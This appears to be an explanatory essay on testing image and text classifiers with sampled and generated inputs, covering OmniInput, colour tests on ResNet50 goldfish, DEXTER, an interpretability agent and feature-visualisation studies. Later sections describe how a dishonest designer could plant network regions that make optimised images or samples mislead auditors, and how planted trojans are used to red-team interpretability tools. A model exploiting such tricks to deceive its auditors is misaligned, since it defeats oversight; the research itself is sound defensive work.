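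Knowing how many inputs receive a high logit doesn't show how many deserve one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OMNIINPUT*, combine the estimated counts with human judgement. They sample inputs from each bin, and people rate from 0 to 1 how well each input matches the target class. The average rating in a bin is r(z), and the estimated number of inputs in it is ρ(z). If the classifier accepts every input with a logit of at least λ, its precision is

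Σ r(z)ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z)

where both sums run over the bins from λ upwards.

The numerator of this fraction estimates the number of true positives, the accepted inputs that belong to the class. Recall is the number of true positives divided by the total number of inputs in the input space that belong to the class. Nobody knows this total, but it is the same for every model, so we can compare two models' recall by comparing their numbers of true positives.

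With invented numbers for a classifier of 1s, the calculation looks like this:

| Logit | Inputs | Average rating | True positives in bin | Precision if the threshold is at the bottom of this bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 100 | 0.9 | 90 | 90% |
| 1 to 2 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 0 to 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 finds 57 times as many 1s and reduces precision to 50%. Lowering it to 0 finds no more 1s and reduces precision to almost zero, because the last bin contains so many inputs.

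Liu and colleagues applied this procedure to several models that recognise the digit 1:

| Model | Test accuracy | Result over all possible images |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network trained with added noise | 99.95% | Relatively high precision and recall, probably the best |
| Fully connected network | 99.95% | Second best |
| Convolutional network trained with added noise | 99.33% | Precision close to zero |
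| Convolutional network | 97.87% | Precision close to zero |

They also tested a residual network trained as an energy-based model, which had relatively good precision but low recall.

The top two models had the same test accuracy, so the ordinary test set could not rank them. Adding other kinds of images to the test set gave conflicting rankings. With Japanese characters as the negative examples, the convolutional network scored higher than the fully connected one, at 93.9 against 92.0 on a measure that combines precision and recall. On EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, the convolutional network scored lower, at 79.4 against 90.7.

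A classifier can have 97.87% accuracy and near-zero precision because the two figures are measured on different inputs. The test set contains only digits, while OmniInput counts every arrangement of pixels equally, and almost none of them look like digits. A classifier trained only on 0s and 1s also has no "neither" option, so it must label noise as one or the other. The low precision matters if an attacker can submit arbitrary images, but it doesn't show how often the classifier will misread scanned digits.

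Liu and colleagues also infer, from how few shapes appear in the sampled images, that the convolutional network doesn't use reliable features such as shape. This doesn't follow, because a network could use both shape and background, and the noise images that reach a high logit through the background alone could vastly outnumber the digits.

### How far a few labels can go

The procedure needs relatively few labels. For the fully connected network, the precision–recall curve settled once people had rated 40 to 50 images per bin. When three people rated the same images, their average ratings agreed for the convolutional network but differed to varying degrees for the other models.

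A stable curve can still give the wrong recall. In the invented example, suppose 1% of the million images in the lowest bin are really 1s. There is a 61% chance that a random sample of 50 would contain none of them, giving an average rating of 0. The estimate would then be 5,090 true positives instead of 15,090. If real bins differ in size by factors like e²⁰⁰⁰, the 1s in a large bin could be too rare for any labelling effort to detect and still outnumber all the others.

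Liu and colleagues considered replacing human ratings with an automatic score, the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better). For the residual network's images with logits from 40 to 43, people gave average ratings of 0.83 to 0.90, and the distance was 360 to 376. For the convolutional network's images with logits from 9 to 12, every average rating was 0, but the distance was slightly better, at 346 to 365. Ranking by the automatic score would therefore have favoured images that contained no recognisable digits.

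They found similar problems outside MNIST. A residual network distinguished aeroplanes from cars with 93.34% accuracy but had almost no precision over all possible images, an estimate based on about 100 sampled images in each of 299 bins. They also trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences. It reached 91% accuracy, but many of the inputs it rated as strongly positive were lists of unrelated words that included "dazzling" or "positive".

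A later version applies the sampler to GPT-2 and Llama 2, which generate text. The bins here group passages by the probability the model assigns them. The most probable passages from GPT-2 mostly repeated a few phrases, such as "grocery stores". Some less probable ones contained contact details, including an email address, which Liu and colleagues masked.

Liu and colleagues leave larger inputs and models to future work because these would need faster samplers. The newest version, *OmniInput* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), covers several versions of GPT-2, the language model OLMo, and image models. It describes the input space as internet-scale data, whereas the 2023 paper emphasised all possible inputs. A frequency among online texts or images would be more useful for predicting everyday errors than a frequency among all combinations of tokens or pixels. Someone assessing a particular system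 would still need to know how closely the online data resemble the inputs it receives.

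## Testing a pattern in the sample on real inputs

A pattern in a generated sample is only a guess about the classifier until it correctly predicts what the classifier does with other inputs. In the two-feature credit model, the guess was that the longer ago applicants opened their last account, the more inquiries it takes to make the model's prediction uncertain. More specifically, the sample suggests that the predicted class changes at eight inquiries for applicants who opened their last account 60 months ago. The lender can check this against such applicants on file. If the model already rejects those with five inquiries, the guess was wrong.

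Photographs are harder to use because two real photographs almost never differ in only one respect. The analyst usually has to alter them, and needs a comparison class on which the alteration should have little effect. Without one, a drop in accuracy might only mean that the classifier does worse on altered photographs in general.

### Goldfish in grey, blue and pink

Kıral and colleagues carried out one complete test of this kind, asking which images ResNet50, trained on ImageNet photographs, would label "goldfish". Their sampler moved through the latent space of a ready-made autoencoder, TAESD. Autoencoders of this type keep colours consistent within small patches but not across a whole picture, so the researchers began with tiny images and raised the resolution in stages, up to 256 by 256 pixels. Each stage was a new MALA run started from an enlarged version of the previous result. The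 guidance function had three terms: the cross-entropy for "goldfish", the error in rebuilding the image, and the distance from the previous stage's latent vector.

Every goldfish image contained orange, and most had a small dark spot in the orange that looked like an eye. The same procedure for "snail" produced curved shapes like antennae. The share of orange images has no clear meaning as a probability, since a colour that appears in the tiny first version of an image tends to remain through the later stages. But the pattern was enough to suggest the hypothesis that ResNet50 relies on colour to recognise goldfish.

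They took 50 real goldfish photographs from the ImageNet validation set and converted them to greyscale. They also swapped pairs of colour channels, the red, green and blue values that make up each pixel, and did the same with five other classes. These are the numbers of correct predictions out of 50:

| Change | Goldfish | Snail | Ox | Broccoli | Cucumber | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 45 | 32 | 46 | 36 | 48 |
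| Greyscale | 34 | 44 | 29 | 44 | 28 | 48 |
| Red and green swapped | 40 | 40 | 26 | 40 | 25 | 49 |
| Red and blue swapped | 31 | 42 | 28 | 42 | 36 | 48 |
| Green and blue swapped | 46 | 41 | 26 | 37 | 31 | 49 |

Colour helps ResNet50 recognise goldfish. If converting the images to greyscale had no systematic effect, a net loss of 14 correct predictions would happen less than once in 700 such tests. The loss was only one for snails and zero for zebras, so greyscale doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy in general.

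With greyscale images, the classifier also lost 22% of its correct predictions for cucumbers, compared with 29% for goldfish, so this test alone hardly distinguishes the two classes. Swapping colour channels does distinguish them. Swapping red and blue turns an orange fish blue but leaves a green cucumber green, and the classifier lost 17 correct predictions for goldfish and none for cucumbers. Swapping red and green turns a cucumber red and an orange fish yellowish green, and the classifier lost 11 correct predictions for cucumbers and 8 for goldfish.

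Swapping the green and blue channels turns an orange fish pink, but ResNet50 still recognised 46 of the 50. "Orange" was therefore too narrow a description of what the classifier uses. Kıral and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on the red channel. That explanation fits the result for the pink fish better than the generated images do.

The classifier still recognised 34 grey fish, presumably by their shape or surroundings, so colour isn't necessary. The test doesn't show whether colour is sufficient. One could check by running ResNet50 on photographs of carrots and oranges to see whether the probability of "goldfish" rises. The swaps also recolour the whole photograph, including the background. Exchanging red and blue turns blue water reddish, and some of the 17 losses may come from the water. Recolouring only the fish would separate the effect of its colour from that of the background.

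The zebra result only partly supports Kıral and colleagues' inference that ResNet50 relies on the animal's black and white rather than, say, the green grass around it. The counts show that the classifier can recognise a zebra without the grass's normal colour. But none of the changes affects black or white, so they can't show that these colours matter. The classifier may respond to the shape of the stripes, whatever their colour.

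They did not test the dark spot. One could do so by covering the eyes in real goldfish photographs and comparing the effect with that of covering an equally large patch elsewhere on the body. This would be a more informative test of the method than testing colour, because anyone could have guessed that colour matters for goldfish without generating an image.

### Claims that existing data can check

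Sometimes the data for a test already exist. When Booth and colleagues removed a small red cylinder from a generated CLEVR scene, the classifier's confident "one sphere" prediction disappeared. One possible explanation is that the classifier mistakes small red cylinders for spheres.

The test set contradicts this rule. CLEVR scenes contain three to ten objects, each with one of three shapes, two sizes and eight colours. If the program that draws the scenes chooses evenly among these options, about 200 of the 15,000 test scenes should contain a small red cylinder and no sphere. Booth and colleagues found only five confident "one sphere" mistakes in the whole test set. Something else in the generated scene must matter too, such as the cylinder's position or the objects near it. Moving the cylinder in small steps would help identify it.

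Their comparison of two digit classifiers also led them to claim that the one adapted to handwritten digits is overconfident, which can be tested on real images. They based this claim on its lower accuracy on confidently labelled generated images (72%, against 80% for the classifier trained only on house numbers). They checked ten images per digit, but detecting a true difference of this size with 80% probability would take about 440 images per classifier.

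The difference may also come from a single mistake. In the images that Booth and colleagues show, every image the adapted classifier confidently labelled as a 1 was really a 0. If the same was true of the ten images they checked for that label, this mistake accounts for 10 of the classifier's 28 errors, and its accuracy on the other nine labels was 72 out of 90, or 80%. The claim would then be that this classifier mistakes certain 0s for 1s, not that adaptation makes a classifier overconfident.

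Both claims are easy to check on the 10,000 labelled digits in the MNIST test set. To test for overconfidence, one would select the digits that each classifier labels with high confidence and compare how accurate those labels are. To test whether the adapted classifier confuses 0s with 1s, one would count how many of the 980 real 0s it labels as 1s. If there are very few, the generated 0s must differ from real ones in some way that affects the classifier's labels.

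### Reports written from generated images

Forming a hypothesis by looking at images takes time and depends on who looks. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes the hypotheses itself. A language model fills the blanks in a sentence that begins "a picture of a", an image generator draws the scene, and the classifier scores the result. Gradients from the score then adjust a learned vector placed before the sentence, which changes the words the language model fills in. This takes about ten minutes per class. To report on possible biases, the system collects 50 images that the classifier assigns to the class. A second model writes a caption for each image, and a third summarises the captions.

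Carnemolla and colleagues checked whether the reports describe the classifier or the language model's own assumptions. They took the most prominent visual cue from each of 30 reports, then generated 100 images from the class name alone and 100 from the name plus the cue. The classifier recognised the class in 64.73% of the first set and 81.06% of the second. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 7 to 25 percentage points. The cue improved recognition for 20 classes, made no difference for 7 that were already at 100%, and reduced it for 3. The largest drop was 17 points, for "rifle" with the cue "individuals in dark clothing".

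These gains could come partly from the image generator. Recognition rose from 6% to 57% for "space bar" and from 0% to 79% for "puck". Both names are ambiguous, and a generator might draw a bar in outer space unless a cue mentions a keyboard. The cue would then raise recognition by helping the generator draw the right object, and we wouldn't learn what the classifier looks for in that object. People could settle this by counting how many images in each set show the intended object. Adding or removing the cue in real photographs would avoid the problem.

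Another experiment used real images from Waterbirds, a dataset in which most water birds appear on water and most land birds on land, so a classifier can do well by using the background. DEXTER's words for both classes described backgrounds: "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for water birds, and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for land birds. Carnemolla and colleagues used these words to sort the photographs by background, then trained a new classifier with a method that concentrates on the group it classifies least accurately.

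With groups based on DEXTER's words, accuracy on the worst group was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% with the same method and the true groups. Wrong words would have produced wrong groups, and the training should then have helped less, so this is good evidence that the generated images had revealed a real weakness. An earlier method also found the weakness, by extracting keywords from captions of misclassified photographs, and reached 90.7%. DEXTER's advantage is that it finds the words without any data, although the retraining still needs the photographs.

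The written reports are less reliable as findings. Carnemolla and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. They trained one on equal numbers of men and women in each group, and the other on too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. The report on the second classifier's younger class mentions a slight emphasis on men, but only after warnings about skin tone and idealised facial features, which nobody had planted. An auditor would have to test all three patterns.

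One hundred people rated such reports at 4.01 out of 5 on average. But they knew from the questions whether each classifier had a gender bias, so the ratings don't show that a reader without that information would have picked out the right warning.

### An agent that has to make predictions

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) make the test part of the search in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. Their agent is a language model that can look up the highest-scoring real photographs, generate and edit images, and run the classifier. It looks for an attribute that raises an object's score, such as a classroom behind a teacher, and experiments until it settles on a description.

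The program then uses the description to generate ten images that should score high and ten that should score low, all containing the object. If the two groups' scores don't separate clearly, the agent examines the failures and starts another round. Most runs take two to four rounds, and the maximum of ten costs about $3.

To find out how often the agent is right, Li and colleagues built 130 models with known preferences. Each combines an object detector with a second detector that lowers the score when a chosen attribute is absent. One such model scores birds higher on beaches. A language model then judged whether the agent's description or a rival's was closer to the true one. When the built-in preference was strong, it chose the agent's in about 60% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. One rival was a similar agent without the prediction step, so that step seems to help only moderately.

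The agent had more trouble with models that depend on two attributes. Li and colleagues built five that require both, such as a detector for benches that are wooden and on a beach, and five that accept either. The agent found both attributes in four of the five models that require both, but in only one of the five that accept either. The version without the prediction step never found both. Li and colleagues think the agent tends to stop once it has found one attribute. For the detector that accepts wooden benches or beach benches, it settled on traditional park benches in natural settings.

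They also replaced half the agent's requests to the image generator with blank ones. The agent detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials and changed its approach or ignored the bad images.

Finally, they tested some of its findings on real photographs. The agent had studied CLIP and YOLOv8, an object detector for driving. It concluded that CLIP associates teachers with classrooms and scientists with traditional laboratories, and that YOLOv8 favours pedestrians near crosswalks and cyclists seen from behind or at an angle. Li and colleagues selected real images with and without each attribute and compared the average scores:

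| Object | Generated, with attribute | Generated, without | Real, with attribute | Real, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (CLIP) | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Scientist (CLIP) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Wine glass (CLIP) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Cyclist (YOLOv8) | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Pedestrian (YOLOv8) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

All five differences have the same sign in real images as in generated ones, which Li and colleagues consider strong support, but their sizes change. The gap for wine glasses shrinks from 0.06 to 0.01, which may not be a real difference, while the gap for cyclists grows from 0.03 to 0.15. The cyclist finding would rank last of the five by its effect on generated images, yet on real photographs that detector's score falls almost to zero when the viewpoint is wrong.

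In the real photographs, people at crosswalks might also be closer to the camera or less hidden by parked cars, and either could raise the detector's score. Painting out the crosswalk in the same photographs would isolate its effect.

*Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) uses edits of this kind throughout. A vision-language model lists attributes for a type of image, arranged from general to specific, such as "beard" and then "goatee". A diffusion model adds each attribute to a set of images, and the program ranks the attributes by the classifier's scores. To save time, it tests specific versions only of the general attributes that score well. This could miss an important subtype if the general attribute has little effect on average. The method also can't find an attribute that the vision-language model didn't list. An edit may also change more than its name suggests.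 Adding a beard to a photograph of a woman could make the whole face look more masculine, so someone has to compare the images before and after.

### Whether generated images help people predict a network

People can only test the patterns they notice, so testing depends on how well they interpret generated images. Most controlled studies of this examine activation maximisation, which produces optimised images instead of samples.

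In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared optimised images with real photographs. Participants saw reference images for one feature map, a group of units that look for the same pattern at different places in an image. They then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% of the time with real photographs that strongly activate the feature map. Without reference images, they did little better than chance.

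Participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with optimised images. Experts did no better than lay people, and photographs still worked better even for feature maps chosen because their optimised images looked easy to interpret. This experiment had only 10 participants, but a second one with 23 gave similar results.

In a follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task. They showed people two altered versions of an image and asked which would activate a unit more strongly. This task is closer to the goldfish test because it requires predicting the effect of a change. Optimised images helped a little, about as much as real photographs did.

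These results support showing people real examples when there are enough of them, but they apply less directly to generated samples. The test images were photographs from the same collection as the real reference images, which probably made those references easier to use. Both kinds of reference also showed extremes, whereas a sample from a Gibbs distribution can show the ordinary range. With a single reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for optimised images and 73% for photographs, and people tended to do better with nine. For some questions there are no real examples to show, as with the CLEVR test set, which contained no confident two-cylinder errors.

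A weakness of the task is that participants can answer correctly by elimination, without knowing what the unit detects. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the images that barely activate a unit show corn. A participant can see that the unit doesn't detect corn and pick the test image that doesn't show it. A control experiment in the same paper replaces the strongly activating images with uninformative ones, so anyone who still scores above 50% must be using elimination.

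Zhou and colleagues collected blind ratings, which favoured sampled images over optimised ones. Each rater also wrote a short description of what the images had in common, and the researchers measured how similar the descriptions were. But raters can agree on a description that is wrong. Borowski and colleagues used a task with a correct answer for every trial, and a similar task could test the descriptions. One person would write a description from the sampled images, and another would use it to predict which new photographs activate the feature.

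### Images that a network's designer can fake

Geirhos and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, raised a more basic objection. They built networks in which the optimised image for a unit is an arbitrary picture unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs. They also proved that optimised images reliably describe only a very small set of functions, which doesn't include neural networks in general. This is because we can infer little about a function's other outputs from the input that gives the highest one, unless we already know a lot about the function.

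In one respect, a sample is harder to fake than a single best input. Suppose half the permitted inputs show the requested behaviour and score 0.1, and a dishonest designer adds a region that scores 0 but contains only one input in a million. A search for the input with the lowest score should end in the planted region. In a sample drawn at a temperature of 0.1, each planted input has 2.7 times the weight of an input that scores 0.1, but planted inputs are so rare that they make up only about five in a million of the sample.

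This protection depends on the score having a lower limit. Cross-entropy can't fall below zero, so a planted region can't score much better than a confident ordinary prediction. But the activation of an internal unit usually has no upper limit, so a designer could make it high enough in the planted region that most of the sample also comes from there.

The designer could also plant a large region, for example by making the network behave one way on anything that looks like a photograph and another way on everything else. If the analyst lets the sampler range over all possible pixels, nearly the whole sample will come from the second group, and its patterns will not be evidence of how the network treats photographs. A realistic generator makes this less likely, but the network might still treat generated pictures differently from real ones. This might also happen by accident in a network whose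 designer planted nothing. In both cases, a test on real photographs would expose the problem, because the pattern would fail to predict the classifier's output.

### Finding faults that somebody planted

The most direct way to measure whether generated inputs help people find faults is to plant a fault and see whether people find it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans of three types, which are faults that make a network misclassify any image containing a particular trigger, such as a small patch. They tested whether 16 attribution methods highlighted the trigger in an image, and how well seven image-synthesis methods helped people discover it.

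Casper and colleagues wrote that the synthesis methods "do more with less". An attribution method can highlight a trigger only if the user already has an image that contains it, whereas a synthesis method doesn't need one. But Casper and colleagues also judged that the synthesis methods had "much room for improvement", and they added two new ones.

Li and colleagues extend this approach to 130 models with subtler faults. A trojan changes the predicted class, while these faults only lower the score when an attribute is missing. They also cover more situations, including biases that run against stereotypes, such as an apron detector that gives higher scores when the wearer is a man. The agent did worse on these counter-stereotypical models, and Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's learned associations limit the hypotheses it generates. The image generator has a similar bias.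 It almost always drew a man when prompted for a person wearing a tie, so the agent needed more rounds to discover that one tie detector gave higher scores to men.

These benchmarks don't compare a Gibbs sample with a single optimised image. The models that accept either of two attributes would suit such a comparison. One optimised image of a bench might show wood, a beach or both, but a viewer couldn't tell from it that either attribute is enough. A sample should contain both wooden benches away from beaches and metal benches on sand, if the sampler reaches both groups. People could look at one image or many, say what the detector responds to, and check their answer on real photographs of benches.
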